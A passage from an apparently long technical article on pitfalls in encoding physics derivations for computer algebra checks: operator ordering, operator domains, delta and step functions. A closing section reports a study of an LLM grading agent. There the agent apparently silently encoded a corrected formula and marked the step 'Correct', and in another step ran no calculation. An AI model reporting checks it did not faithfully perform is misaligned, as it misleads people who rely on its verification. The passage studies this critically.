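which is zero whenever the premise holds but generally not without it. A translator who expands to third order without stating it will see a correct formula fail. In Mathematica, one can introduce a third generator c for the commutator and declare the single relation `b**a - a**b + c`. The unlisted pairs then commute, which for once is exactly what the formula requires.

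The 2 × 2 matrices from the start of this section don't satisfy the premise. Their commutator is diag(1, −1), which does not commute with A. Multiplying the exponentials gives e^A e^B = ((2, 1), (1, 1)), while the formula gives a matrix whose top left entry is about 2.30. The results differ because the formula doesn't apply to these matrices, so the mismatch is not evidence against it.

### Giving a derivative something to act on

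In wave mechanics p is −iħ d/dx, and a derivative with nothing after it has no value. To check a claim about such operators, physicists let both sides act on an arbitrary function ψ(x), the test function. For the basic commutator,

[x, p]ψ = x(−iħψ′) + iħ(xψ)′ = −iħxψ′ + iħψ + iħxψ′ = iħψ.

The nonzero commutator of x and p comes from the product rule, when the derivative in p acts on the x in xψ. If the translator leaves out ψ and makes p a plain symbol, the commutator is zero.

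Another encoding keeps the derivative but applies it only to the symbols written to its right. Then px becomes −iħ times the derivative of x, which is −iħ, and xp becomes 0 because the derivative acts only on an implicit 1. The difference xp − px is iħ, which is correct, but the translator has in effect chosen ψ = 1, which can hide errors. When applied to 1, both sides of the true identity [x, p²] = 2iħp are zero, but so are both sides of the false claim [x, p²] = 7iħp. With a general ψ, the left side is 2ħ²ψ′, so only the factor 2 is correct.

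The harmonic oscillator shows what a lost term can do to the physics. With the mass, the frequency and ħ all set to 1, its energy operator is H = (p² + x²)/2. Treating x and p as numbers suggests the factorisation H = (x − ip)(x + ip)/2. Since ip is d/dx in these units, acting on ψ gives

½(x − d/dx)(xψ + ψ′) = ½(x²ψ − ψ″ − ψ) = Hψ − ½ψ.

The missing ½ is the energy of the oscillator's lowest state. The factorisation without it gives a lowest energy of zero, but still passes a check that uses commuting symbols.

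The same kind of term appears whenever one differential operator follows another. Hankin (2022), which documents an R package, gives the general case for first-order operators. Applying g ∂/∂x and then f ∂/∂x gives fg ∂²/∂x² plus f (∂g/∂x) ∂/∂x, because the derivative in f ∂/∂x also acts on g. Typeset formulas often don't make clear what a derivative acts on. For example, ∂ₓfψ can mean (∂ₓf)ψ or ∂ₓ(fψ), which are x and 2x when f = ψ = x.

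In SymPy, a simple, faithful encoding of p is a Python function that takes an expression and returns `-I*hbar*diff(expression, x)`. The translator creates ψ as an undefined function of x and compares `x*p(psi) - p(x*psi)` with `I*hbar*psi`. The quantum module also has a `DifferentialOperator`, but the user must specify which function inside it stands for the wavefunction, according to SymPy's documentation. Maple's Physics package can apply a commutator to a quantum state before expanding it. In *Quantum Commutation Rules Basics*, a post on a Maple users' site, the package at first leaves p acting on the product F(X)ψ unexpanded because p has not yet been defined as linear.

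It is also possible to check such claims without a test function, if the program knows the product rule as a relation between operators. Mathematicians call the result a Weyl algebra. For each variable x it contains a derivative, confusingly written `dx`, with the rule `dx*x = x*dx + 1`. The program's documentation, Macaulay2's *Weyl algebras*, prints `dx*dy*x*y` as

`x*y*dx*dy + x*dx + y*dy + 1`.

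Commuting symbols would give only the first term. The elements of a Weyl algebra are polynomials in the variables and the derivatives with respect to them, so representing a potential such as 1/r takes extra work.

Wolfram's *WeylAlgebra* checks a product in such an algebra by applying it to (2x + 3y)³ and comparing the result with that of applying the two operators in succession. This catches many mistakes, but 3 ∂/∂x − 2 ∂/∂y gives zero on every function of 2x + 3y, so a product that is wrong by that operator would still pass. Testing on an undefined function of x and y would catch the error.

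### Replacing operators with finite matrices

Matrix products preserve order automatically, so matrices are an attractive substitute for operators. The oscillator has levels n = 0, 1, 2 and so on. The ladder operator a lowers the level by one and multiplies by √n, while a† raises it by one and multiplies by √(n + 1). They satisfy [a, a†] = 1 exactly.

A computer can store only finitely many levels. With the four levels from 0 to 3, a†a is diag(0, 1, 2, 3), as it should be. The product aa† ought to be diag(1, 2, 3, 4), but raising level 3 leads to a level that the matrix doesn't have, so the last entry is 0. The commutator is

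[a, a†] = diag(1, 1, 1, −3).

A script that compares this with the identity matrix reports a failure, although the formula is correct.

Using more levels doesn't remove the problem. The trace of a matrix is the sum of its diagonal entries, and AB and BA always have the same trace, so every commutator of finite matrices has trace 0. The entry −3 brings the total to zero, and with five levels it becomes −4. The N × N identity matrix has trace N, so it can't be a commutator. Gieres uses this argument in *Mathematical surprises and Dirac's formalism in quantum mechanics* to show that no finite matrices satisfy the relation between position and momentum. In infinitely many dimensions the identity has no trace, so the contradiction disappears.

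Such a check can still be useful if the translator compares the two sides only for starting levels from which no term goes past the top level. For [a, a†], this excludes level 3. Products that raise the level further exclude more starting levels. Since (a†)² goes up two levels, the matrices reproduce the identity [a, (a†)²] = 2a† from levels 0 and 1, but from level 2 they give −2√3 where the true coefficient is 2√3. A mistake in the formula itself, such as a factor of 3 in place of 2, already shows at level 0.

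A cut-off can also make a false claim pass a check. Lowering four times from any of the four levels gives zero, so the four-level matrices satisfy a⁴ = 0. This equation is false for the real oscillator and for five-level matrices, so it is worth running a check at two sizes.

Finite matrices represent spin exactly because a particle's spin has only finitely many independent states, but each matrix size covers only one value of the spin. For example, S_x S_y = −S_y S_x holds for the spin-½ matrices but not for the spin-1 matrices.

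### Normal ordering, time ordering and anticommuting variables

Some notation instructs the reader to rearrange a product. In quantum field theory, colons around an expression mean normal ordering, which moves every a† to the left of every a and ignores the commutators. Thus

:aa†: = a†a, whereas aa† = a†a + 1.

If the translator drops the colons and uses non-commuting symbols, the first equation becomes aa† = a†a and a correct step fails.

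Commuting symbols are a good encoding for operators inside normal-ordering colons. For example, :(a + a†)²: equals (a†)² + 2a†a + a², the same expansion as if a and a† commuted. Without the colons, the square has an additional 1. The same symbol may therefore need to be commuting in one part of a line and noncommuting in another, which a translator can't reproduce by declaring each symbol once at the top of the script.

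Normal ordering depends on the written expression and not just on the operator it represents. The operators aa† and a†a + 1 are equal, but :aa†: is a†a while :a†a + 1: is a†a + 1. If a program uses the commutation relation to rewrite aa† before normal ordering it, the result is too large by 1. SymPy has two functions whose names are easy to confuse. `normal_ordered_form` rewrites a product and keeps the terms from the commutators, while `normal_order` discards them.

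Time ordering, written T, puts operators with later times to the left. T{A(t₁)B(t₂)} is A(t₁)B(t₂) if t₁ is later and B(t₂)A(t₁) if t₂ is later, so a single product can't represent both cases. Physicists use T in the formula for how a quantum state changes when the Hamiltonian varies with time. To see its effect, let the Hamiltonian be A for one unit of time and then B for another, with the 2 × 2 matrices from before, and omit the usual factor −i/ħ to keep the numbers real. Time ordering gives

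e^B e^A = ((1, 1), (1, 2)).

Without the time-ordering operator T, the formula gives e^(A+B), whose diagonal entries are both 1.54 and whose off-diagonal entries are both 1.18. If the Hamiltonians at different times commute, the formula gives the same result with or without T, so testing the encoding on a constant Hamiltonian shows very little about whether it handles T correctly.

Anticommuting variables, which physicists use for particles such as electrons, change sign when they swap places, so θη = −ηθ. Setting η = θ gives θ² = −θ², so θ² = 0, and the exponential series for e^(θη) stops at 1 + θη. SymPy symbols can be set as commuting or non-commuting, but neither setting expresses this rule. The sum θη + ηθ should be zero, but SymPy gives 2θη with commuting symbols and leaves the sum unchanged with non-commuting ones.

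Mathematica has built-in structures for such variables, but the translator must choose the right one. Wolfram lists an "Anticommutative" structure, which only reverses the sign when two different variables are swapped, and a "Grassmann" structure, which also sets the squares to zero. A correct step that uses θ² = 0 fails under "Anticommutative". Wolfram also lists a "Dirac" structure for the gamma matrices of relativistic quantum mechanics. The squares of these matrices are 1 or −1 depending on the metric signature, so the translator has to check whether the program and the text use the same signature.

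### Errors that correct ordering does not reveal

A derivation can keep its operators in the correct order and still reach a false conclusion. Gieres collects several examples and traces most of them to ignoring an operator's domain, the set of functions to which it may be applied. An operator consists of this domain and a rule, such as "differentiate and multiply by −iħ". Boundary conditions are usually part of the domain. Operators with the same rule and different domains are different, but a SymPy function for p contains only the rule.

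One of the examples concerns rotation about an axis. The angular momentum is L_z = −iħ d/dφ, where φ is the angle, and [L_z, φ] = −iħ by the product rule. Its states of definite angular momentum are ψ_m = e^(imφ)/√(2π), with L_z ψ_m = mħψ_m for each integer m. Now take the average of the commutator in one of these states. The right side gives −iħ. On the left, L_z is Hermitian, meaning that inside an average it can act on the function to its left instead of the one to its right. That gives

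mħ⟨φ⟩ − mħ⟨φ⟩ = 0,

so −iħ = 0. A program that knows the commutation relation and the rule for Hermitian operators would accept each of these moves.

The problem is that L_z is Hermitian only on functions with the same value at φ = 0 and φ = 2π. The product φψ_m is 0 at one end and √(2π) at the other, so it lies outside the domain. Writing the average of L_zφ as an integral reveals the mistake. Direct calculation gives −iħ + mħπ, while moving L_z to the left gives mħπ. The missing −iħ is the boundary term from integration by parts.

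This error affects a familiar result. Copying the usual derivation of the uncertainty relation for x and p suggests that ΔL_z Δφ ≥ ħ/2. In the state ψ_m the angular momentum is certain, so ΔL_z = 0, while Δφ is finite (π/√3). The product is 0. Gieres derives a corrected lower bound,

(ħ/2) |1 − 2π|ψ(2π)|²|,

which is zero for ψ_m, as it should be.

In another example, a particle sits in a box with impenetrable walls at x = −a and x = a, and its wavefunction is proportional to a² − x². Inside the box, H is −(ħ²/2m) d²/dx². Applying it twice involves a fourth derivative, which is zero for this function, so the average of H² seems to be zero. SymPy or Mathematica would confirm the derivative and the integral. However, adding up the squared energy levels, each weighted by its probability, gives

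⟨H²⟩ = 15ħ⁴/(8m²a⁴).

The second value is correct. Functions in the domain of H² must have a second derivative that vanishes at the walls, and this wavefunction's doesn't, so the first integral, though evaluated correctly, isn't the average of H². The wavefunction is in the domain of H, so a safe encoding applies H once and integrates |Hψ|², which gives the correct value in one line.

A translator could also notice the mistake by calculating the average energy, ⟨H⟩ = 5ħ²/(4ma²). If ⟨H²⟩ were 0, the variance of the energy, ⟨H²⟩ − ⟨H⟩², would be negative, which is impossible.

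Boundary terms can survive at infinity too. The operator A = px³ + x³p looks Hermitian, and a Hermitian operator has only real eigenvalues. Yet Gieres gives a function,

f(x) = |x|^(−3/2) e^(−1/(4x²))/√2, with f(0) = 0,

that satisfies Af = −iħf. Differentiating confirms the equation, and the integral of f² over the whole line is 1, so f looks like an acceptable wavefunction. But it decreases too slowly. The boundary term contains x³f², which tends to ½ on the far right and −½ on the far left, so integration by parts leaves something behind. A check of Af = −iħf should pass, because the equation is true. The false step is the claim that A is Hermitian when it acts on f, and to test that, the translator has to encode the two integrals and their limits.

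Even for a single operator, the boundary conditions can determine whether eigenfunctions exist. On the interval from 0 to 1, the momentum operator with ψ(0) = ψ(1) has the eigenfunctions e^(2πinx) for every integer n. If ψ must instead vanish at both ends, −iħψ′ = pψ has only the solution ψ = 0, so there are no eigenfunctions. The differential equation is the same in both cases, so a script that only substitutes e^(2πinx) into it passes under either condition. A faithful encoding also evaluates the function at 0 and 1.

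## Delta functions, step functions and singular points

A point charge has a definite total charge but no size, so its charge density is zero everywhere except where the charge is. For a unit charge at the origin of a line, physicists write the density as δ(x), the Dirac delta function, and require its integral over the line to be 1.

The delta function is usually described as zero everywhere except at one point, with an integral of 1. No ordinary function has both properties, because a function that is zero everywhere except at one point has integral zero, whatever its value there. SymPy and Mathematica still let users type a delta function almost anywhere a function could go, and some of those inputs have no meaning.

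The step function θ(x) is 0 for negative x and 1 for positive x, and its derivative is δ(x). The value of θ(0) varies between texts.

### Definition by test functions

Mathematicians define δ as a distribution, a rule that turns each test function φ into a number. As MathWorld's *Delta Function* explains, the rule for δ returns the value of φ at 0:

∫ δ(x) φ(x) dx = φ(0).

The integral sign here is only notation for the rule. A test function must now be smooth and vanish outside a bounded region, whereas in the last section it could be any function that an operator acts on. NIST's *Distributions* states the second condition in terms of the function's support. MathWorld also allows a wider class, which includes Gaussians and is easier to use in a computer algebra system. Two distributions are equal if they return the same number for every test function.

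The definition permits several operations:

- **Differentiation.** Integration by parts moves the derivative onto φ and changes the sign. For the step function this gives −∫ φ′ dx from 0 to ∞, which is φ(0), so θ′ = δ. The general formula in MaRDI's *1.16.E12*, an entry in a database of mathematical formulas, says that the nth derivative of δ returns (−1)ⁿ times the nth derivative of φ at the singular point.
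- **Multiplication by a smooth function g.** The factor g joins φ, so xδ(x) returns 0 · φ(0) and is therefore zero.
- **A change of variable.** If g has only simple zeros x_i, then δ(g(x)) is the sum of δ(x − x_i)/|g′(x_i)|. SymPy's documentation expands δ(x² + x − 2) into δ(x − 1)/3 + δ(x + 2)/3.

Each can go wrong in an encoding. In g(x)δ′(x), for example, a translator may want to set x = 0 in g, as is correct for g(x)δ(x). But the derivative also acts on g:

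g(x)δ′(x) = g(0)δ′(x) − g′(0)δ(x).

For g = x this is −δ(x), while setting x = 0 first gives zero.

SymPy can get the change of variable wrong when it rewrites δ(g(x)) as a `SingularityFunction`, a notation used for quantities such as point loads on beams. In the source code of SymPy 1.9, this conversion uses only the first zero of g it finds and omits the factor 1/|g′|. For example, δ(x² − 1) equals ½δ(x − 1) + ½δ(x + 1), but the conversion would return either δ(x − 1) or δ(x + 1). The correct and incorrect forms both integrate to 1 over the real line, so that integral doesn't reveal the mistake. Multiplying by x before integrating does, because the correct result is 0 and the incorrect one is 1 or −1.

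The definition doesn't give δ a value at x = 0, and it doesn't cover δ(x²), because x² has a double zero there. It also gives no general meaning to a product of two distributions that are singular at the same point. Products in different variables are fine, so δ(x)δ(y)δ(z) validly represents a point charge in three dimensions.

### A delta at the end of an integral

Suppose an integral starts exactly where the delta is. Stopping at 0 is the same as multiplying by a step:

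∫ δ(x) φ(x) dx from 0 to ∞ = ∫ θ(x) δ(x) φ(x) dx over the whole line.

The function θφ jumps at 0, so it isn't a test function and the definition of δ doesn't give the integral a value. Replacing δ with a narrow bump of area 1 doesn't give a unique value either. For φ = 1, the integral is 1 if the bump lies just to the right of 0, 0 if it lies just to the left, and 1/2 if it is centred at 0.

SymPy's documentation warns that the delta "only makes sense in definite integrals" and states that the integral of f(x)δ(x − x₀) from a to b equals f(x₀) if a ≤ x₀ ≤ b, which includes both endpoints. The formula in *DiracDelta*, from Wolfram's online function collection, uses strict inequalities, which exclude them.

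Including both endpoints leads to a contradiction, as Leonid Kovalev pointed out in *does this Piecewise integration look right?*, a mailing list thread started by Smith (2018). The integrals of δ(x) from −1 to 0 and from 0 to 1 would each be 1, but the integral from −1 to 1 is also 1. Excluding both endpoints gives 0 + 0 = 1. Kovalev suggested counting only the lower endpoint, which makes the parts add up, but the substitution x → −x then turns an integral of 1 into an integral of 0. To keep both additivity and this symmetry, the integral over each half must be 1/2.

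SymPy's integration code gives 1/2, despite the stated rule. In SymPy's source, the antiderivative of δ(x) is `Heaviside(x)`, SymPy's name for θ. According to the documentation, `Heaviside(0)` is 1/2 from version 1.9 onwards and was undefined before then. Benjamin (2021) announced that version in October 2021 in *SymPy 1.9 is now released!*. A hand calculation from the code therefore gives 1 − 1/2 = 1/2 for the integral from 0 to 1.

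Mathematica's results depend on the version and the command. Pillsy (2007), in *Integrating DircaDelta[x]*, used Mathematica 6 and got 1/2 for the integral of δ(x) from −∞ to 0. Bartlett, in *Integrating using one sided limits*, used version 10 and tried to find the Laplace transform of δ(t), which is the integral of δ(t)e^(−st) from 0 to ∞. Entering the integral gave `1 - HeavisideTheta[0]`, while the built-in `LaplaceTransform` gave 1.

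| System | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematica 6 (July 2007) | integral of δ(x) from −∞ to 0 | 1/2 |
| Mathematica 10 | integral of δ(t)e^(−st) from 0 to ∞ | 1 − HeavisideTheta[0] |
| Mathematica 10 | `LaplaceTransform` of δ(t) | 1 |
| SymPy 1.9 or later, by hand from the code | integral of δ(x) from 0 to 1 | 1/2 |
| SymPy 1.14, from a documented example | contribution of δ(t) to a Laplace transform | 1 |

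The last row comes from SymPy's *Integrals*, which defines the Laplace transform with a lower limit just below 0, so the integral includes the whole delta. In its example, the transform of δ(t) − ae^(−at) is s/(a + s). The exponential term contributes −a/(a + s), so the delta contributes 1.

A circuit textbook that writes the lower limit as 0 usually means 0⁻. A translator who copies the 0 into SymPy's `integrate` will get 1/2, so the correct value, 1, will fail a check against that result. Daniel Lichtblau advised Bartlett to integrate from a, with the assumption a < 0. Mathematica then returns 1, and the limit as a rises to 0 is trivial. With the opposite assumption, a ≥ 0, Mathematica returned `HeavisideTheta[-a]`, which is undefined at a = 0, but the problem doesn't show until somebody substitutes that value.

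A symbolic limit of integration can also give a wrong answer. When Pillsy integrated δ(x) from −∞ to a, Mathematica 6 returned 1 for every real a. At a = −1 the correct answer is 0, because the interval ends before x = 0, where the delta is located.

### A kicked oscillator

The value of θ(0) can change the physics. One example in Wolfram's *HeavisideTheta* solves

w″ + k²w = δ(t), with w(0) = 0 and w′(0) = 1.

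This describes an oscillator that receives a sharp kick at t = 0. After solving the equation, the example replaces `HeavisideTheta[0]` with 1. Solving by hand shows why:

w(t) = θ(t) sin(kt)/k + B sin(kt)/k, with B = 1 − θ(0).

If θ(0) = 1, then B = 0 and the oscillator is at rest until the kick. With SymPy's default of θ(0) = 1/2, B = 1/2, so the oscillator moves at speed 1/2 just before the kick and 3/2 just after it. The condition w′(0) = 1 fixes only the average of these two speeds.

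The velocity jumps at t = 0, so "the velocity at t = 0" is ambiguous. It is safer to require w = 0 for all t < 0, which avoids specifying the value at the jump. If a step function's value at zero matters, SymPy accepts it as a second argument, as in `Heaviside(x, 1)`. `Heaviside(x, nan)` is useful for checking because evaluating it at zero gives `nan` (not a number) instead of a plausible fraction.

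Mathematica has two step functions. `HeavisideTheta[0]` stays unevaluated, while `UnitStep[0]` is 1, as a Brown University course page notes. According to Wolfram's *DiracDelta*, only `HeavisideTheta` gives a delta function when differentiated. The derivative of `UnitStep` is a piecewise function that is zero on both sides of the jump, so the false equation θ′ = 0 passes a check at any nonzero x.

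SymPy can lose a delta in a similar way. Its documentation shows `DiracDelta(x)` rewritten as a piecewise expression that is `DiracDelta(0)` at x = 0 and 0 elsewhere. Smith integrated a similar expression from −1 to 1, with the delta confined to x = 0, and got 0. SymPy treats this integrand as an ordinary function that differs from zero at only one point. When the expression included the delta for all x < 2, the result was 1.

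### Products singular at the same point

The value 1/2 keeps integrals additive, but it doesn't make θδ an ordinary product. Away from x = 0, θ is 0 or 1, so θ² = θ. Differentiating both sides gives

2θδ = δ, so θδ = δ/2.

Similarly, θ³ = θ gives

3θ²δ = δ, so θ²δ = δ/3.

But θ² = θ also means that θ²δ = θδ = δ/2. If θ(0) = 1/2, substituting this value into θ² gives θ²δ = δ/4, so the same product now has three different coefficients.

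To see what went wrong, let s(x) be a smooth step that rises from 0 to 1 over a short distance, and let its derivative s′ replace δ. Then s² is not equal to s while the step is rising, which is where s′ is nonzero. The integral of sⁿs′ across the step is 1/(n + 1), because sⁿs′ is the derivative of sⁿ⁺¹/(n + 1).

| Product | Smooth step and its own derivative | Replace θⁿ with θ first | Substitute θ(0) = 1/2 |
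|---|---|---|---|
| θδ | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| θ²δ | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| θ³δ | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/8 |

All three methods agree on θδ (first row), so a translator who tests the encoding only on that product would see no problem. SymPy's integration code evaluates the other factors at the location of the delta. Applying this rule by hand gives the values in the last column, including 1/4 for the integral of θ²δ from −1 to 1. Wolfram lists θδ among the products that Mathematica cannot define.

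Even the first column depends on smoothing both factors together. If the step rises just before the bump, the integral of their product is 1, and if it rises just after, the integral is 0. A translator therefore needs to know how the step and the delta are related in the physical problem.

The force on a charged conductor is a case where the text supplies that relation. The electric field is 0 inside the conductor and σ/ε₀ just outside, where σ is the charge per unit area. The charge density is σδ(x), so the force per unit area is

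∫ σδ(x) (σ/ε₀)θ(x) dx = σ²/(2ε₀).

The factor 1/2 is correct because the charge produces the jump in the field, so the density ρ equals ε₀E′ however thin the charged layer is. A faithful encoding substitutes ε₀E′ for ρ and integrates ε₀EE′, which gives ε₀E²/2 without multiplying distributions.

The square of a delta function has no finite integral. A narrow box of width w and height 1/w approximates the delta function and has area 1, but the area under its square is 1/w, which grows without limit as w shrinks. SymPy accepts the input anyway. In the thread that Smith started, Kovalev commented "garbage in, garbage out" and showed that SymPy returns `DiracDelta(0)` for the integral of `DiracDelta(x)**2` from −1 to 1.

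Treating δ(0) as a number leads to contradictions. Since δ(2x) = δ(x)/2, the integral of δ(2x)² should be δ(0)/4, but substituting u = 2x gives δ(0)/2. Such squares arise in scattering theory, where physicists usually let the process last for a finite time T and replace 2πδ(0) with T. A translator should include T in the encoding from the start and take T to infinity only after dividing by T to get a rate.

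### The Laplacian of 1/r

No delta appears in the formula 1/r, so it is easy to miss the one in its Laplacian. For a function of r alone, the Laplacian is (1/r²)(r²f′)′. With f = 1/r, r²f′ is −1, a constant, so the result is 0. The complete formula is

∇²(1/r) = −4πδ³(r),

where δ³(r) is the delta function in three dimensions.

If a translator has the system compute ∇²(1/r) with the formula for the Laplacian, the result is 0. The false step ∇²(1/r) = 0 therefore passes, while the correct step, ∇²(1/r) = −4πδ³(r), leaves a remainder of 4πδ³(r) and fails. In electrostatics, 1/r is proportional to the potential of a point charge and its Laplacian to the charge density, so the false step would mean that there is no charge anywhere.

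The formula fails only at r = 0, where 1/r has no derivative. One way to recover the missing term is to replace 1/r with 1/√(r² + ε²), which is smooth everywhere if ε is positive. Then

r²f′ = −r³/(r² + ε²)^(3/2),

and differentiating and dividing by r² gives

∇²f = −3ε²/(r² + ε²)^(5/2).

Integrating this over all space means multiplying it by 4πr², the area of a sphere of radius r, and integrating over r. The result is 4π times the change in r²f′ between r = 0 and infinity, which is −4π for every ε. About 98.5% of the integral comes from within 10ε of the origin, so the contribution moves towards the origin as ε shrinks.

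Integrating first and then letting ε go to 0 gives −4π, but taking the limit first gives 0 at every r > 0 and loses the delta. Wolfram warns that Mathematica's `Limit` does not produce a delta as the limit of smooth functions.

Second derivatives in separate directions have a similar hidden term:

∂_i∂_j(1/r) = (3x_i x_j − r²δ_ij)/r⁵ − (4π/3) δ_ij δ³(r).

Here δ_ij is the Kronecker delta. Ordinary differentiation gives only the first part. The proton's magnetic field contains a term like the second part, and this term causes the energy splitting in hydrogen's ground state that produces the 21-centimetre radio line. The first part averages to zero in that state, so a derivation that lost the delta function would predict no splitting.

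### Dividing by a factor that can vanish

Solving x f(x) = 1 by division gives f(x) = 1/x. This is the only solution among ordinary functions on x ≠ 0, but among distributions there are more. Since xδ(x) = 0, adding cδ(x) doesn't affect the equation for any constant c:

f(x) = PV(1/x) + cδ(x).

PV stands for the Cauchy principal value, which gives 1/x a definite integral across x = 0.

Dividing xf(x) = 1 by x loses a term cδ(x), where c is an arbitrary constant. Every value of c passes the usual check of substituting the solution back into the equation. SymPy's documentation gives 0 for the integral of xδ(x), so the extra term would disappear from what remains after substitution. Dividing x²f(x) = 1 by x² loses two terms, one in δ(x) and one in δ′(x).

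The lost term can be the whole answer. An oscillator with no driving force satisfies x″ + ω₀²x = 0. A Fourier transform turns this into

(ω₀² − ω²) X(ω) = 0.

Dividing by the bracket gives X = 0, which would mean the oscillator cannot move. The correct solution is a combination of δ(ω − ω₀) and δ(ω + ω₀), which describes oscillation at the frequency ω₀. A script that cancels the bracket would not flag X = 0 as wrong.

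Taking the principal value is a choice to leave out a small gap from −η to η and then let η go to 0. This makes the integral of 1/x from −1 to 1 equal 0 by symmetry, whereas a gap from −η to 2η gives −log 2. Neither system can infer the intended gap from the formula 1/x, so in SymPy the user has to request the principal value with `principal_value()`.

One example on the same page gives 0 for the principal value of 1/x³ from −10 to 10, which also relies on symmetry. Multiplying the integrand by x gives 1/x², whose integral diverges even with a symmetric gap around 0. The result 0 therefore doesn't justify using the same rule to treat 1/x³ as a distribution.

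Physicists often settle the value of c by writing iε in the denominator, with ε small and positive:

1/(x + iε) = x/(x² + ε²) − iε/(x² + ε²).

The first term tends to PV(1/x). The area under ε/(x² + ε²) is π, so the second tends to −iπδ(x), and c = −iπ. With x − iε, c would be +iπ. In the formula for a system's response to a force, this sign can determine whether the response comes before or after the force.

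A translator who drops iε because it is "infinitesimal" loses this information. At any fixed x ≠ 0, all three versions tend to 1/x, so sampling such points won't distinguish them. The encoding should declare ε positive, evaluate the integral, and then take the limit. If the integral is instead a principal value, the encoding needs to specify that.

### Why sampling misses these terms, and what to do instead

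A delta function is zero everywhere except at its singular point, which a random test point almost never hits. In SymPy, `DiracDelta(1)` returns 0, so the false claim 7δ(x) = 0 passes at x = 1 and at every other nonzero number. Wolfram says that numerical routines typically miss contributions from single points.

Smoothing alone doesn't solve the problem. With ε = 0.001, the smoothed Laplacian of 1/r is about −0.0001 at r = 1/2 and −3 × 10⁹ at r = 0. The first value is well within the tolerance of 0.001 that Greiner-Petter and colleagues used for their formula tests.

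A particle attracted to a single point shows how much a sampled check can miss. In units where the mass and ħ are 1, its wave equation is

−½ψ″ − gδ(x)ψ = Eψ,

where g is positive and measures the strength of the attraction. Try ψ = e^(−κ|x|), with κ positive. Away from x = 0, ψ″ = κ²ψ, so the equation holds with E = −κ²/2 for any κ. A check at x = 1, 2 and 3 would accept κ = 17g as readily as κ = g.

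To include the point x = 0, multiply both sides by a test function and integrate over the whole line. Moving the two derivatives from ψ to φ gives

−½ ∫ψφ″ dx − gφ(0) = E ∫ψφ dx.

Integrating by parts on each side of the kink in ψ shows that

∫ψφ″ dx = κ² ∫ψφ dx − 2κφ(0).

With E = −κ²/2, the difference between the two sides of the equation is therefore (κ − g)φ(0). It vanishes for every test function only if κ = g, so the particle has one bound state, with energy −g²/2.

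The same method checks the Laplacian of 1/r without introducing ε. Take φ = e^(−r²), whose Laplacian is (4r² − 6)e^(−r²), and move the derivatives onto it:

∫ (1/r) ∇²φ d³r = 4π ∫ (4r³ − 6r) e^(−r²) dr = 4π(2 − 3) = −4π,

with r running from 0 to ∞. This agrees with −4πφ(0). The claim ∇²(1/r) = 0 would give 0, and a claim with −2πδ³(r) would give −2π. The system only has to do an ordinary integral, since the singular derivative no longer appears.

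If φ is a Gaussian centred on the singular point, its slope there is zero, so it can't detect an extra term such as 7δ′(x). In one dimension, a better choice is e^(−(x − a)²), with a as a real symbol. If the two sides agree for every a, they are equal as distributions, provided that they don't grow too fast at infinity. This works because the Fourier transform of a Gaussian is never zero, so integrating against all the shifted copies loses no information. Agreement at a few numerical values of a is weaker evidence.

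Some formulas make sense only under such an integral. One is

∫ e^(ikx) dx = 2πδ(k),

with x running over the whole line. The left side doesn't converge for any real k, and Wolfram notes that `Integrate` never returns a delta for an integral of smooth functions, although `FourierTransform` can. Entering the integral literally, which is usually the safest way to fix a Fourier convention, doesn't work here. Instead, multiply by e^(−k²/2) and integrate over k first. This turns the left side into ∫ √(2π) e^(−x²/2) dx = 2π, and the right side is also 2π. A missing factor of 2π would leave 1 on the right.

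The zero transforms of sine and cosine mentioned earlier fail a test of this kind. The transform of cos x has two equal deltas, at k = 1 and k = −1, so testing it with a Gaussian centred at k = 0 gives a nonzero result. For sin x the deltas have opposite signs and their contributions cancel, so the same test cannot distinguish the correct transform from the false answer 0. A Gaussian centred at any a other than 0 gives a nonzero result for sin x and reveals the error.

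## When a language model writes the encoding

A language model that writes an encoding has to make all the choices described so far. It also adds a risk that, when a derivation contains a wrong formula, the model will instead encode the correct one from its training.

### A grading agent for physics solutions

Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Test-time Scaling Techniques in Theoretical Physics*, used model-written SymPy scripts to choose among many attempts at the same problem. The problems came from TPBench, a set of 57 in high-energy theory and cosmology. For each problem, a language model wrote 50 solutions, and a program grouped the solutions whose final formulas gave the same values at five inputs. The same model, now able to run code, then graded one solution from each group.

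The agent's instructions are to divide the derivation into numbered steps and write a SymPy script that performs each calculation and prints the result. If a script stops with an error, the agent rewrites it and runs it again. If the printed result doesn't match the solution, the agent records a mistake in that step. At the end, it scores the whole solution 0 or 1. The pipeline repeats this ten times and averages the scores, and if several solutions have about the same average, the model compares them in pairs.

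The table shows the percentage of problems solved on the two hardest levels, which have 14 and 11 problems.

| Method | Gemini 2.5 Pro, level 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, level 5 | o4-mini-high, level 4 | o4-mini-high, level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single attempt, on average | 63.3 | 29.3 | 53.0 | 21.1 |
| Four or more rounds of rethinking | 68.6 | 28.2 | 52.9 | 20.0 |
| Model judges solutions without SymPy | 71.4 | 27.3 | 64.3 | 18.2 |
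| Majority vote | 78.6 | 36.4 | 71.4 | 27.3 |
| SymPy grading agent | 71.4 | 54.5 | 71.4 | 36.4 |
| At least one of 50 attempts correct | 85.7 | 63.6 | 78.6 | 54.5 |

With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the agent picked a correct solution for 6 of the 11 hardest problems, while a majority vote did so for 4. On level 4, the agent got one fewer problem right than the vote. These numbers are small, and they don't isolate the effect of SymPy because the agent also rereads each step. Gao and colleagues credit both SymPy and the rereading.

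The scores also don't show how well the agent translates. On average it split a solution into 8.2 steps, wrote a script for 83% of the steps and, by its own assessment, got 88% of them correct. Gao and colleagues announce a comparison with manual grading but report no results. They say the agent can't handle general tensor manipulations or path integrals, and can only partly handle limits and approximations. The agent flagged some correct but advanced steps as unverifiable and marked the solutions down, so an inconclusive check could count as a failure.

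Gao and colleagues print two graded solutions. One, about the distribution of dark matter, needs the integral of X P(X) from ν to infinity, where P is a Gaussian with standard deviation σ. The solution gave

(σ²/√(2π)) e^(−ν²/(2σ²)),

while SymPy returned the same formula with σ in place of σ². The agent correctly reported the extra factor. (A numerical check with σ = 1 would have missed it.)

The agent may have silently corrected an error in the last step of the same solution. The solution's final formula contains 1 + erfc(y), where erf is the error function and erfc(y) = 1 − erf(y). The printed script has 1 + erf(y), which follows from the solution's previous line, and the agent marked the step "Correct". At y = 1 the two expressions are about 1.16 and 1.84. The difference could also be a typesetting slip in the paper. The overall score was unaffected because the solution had already failed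 on the extra σ.

The other solution concerns particle production in an expanding universe, and Gao and colleagues call its verification less convincing. In one step the agent ran no calculation at all and wrote its reasoning in the script's comments. In another, it disputed the imaginary part of

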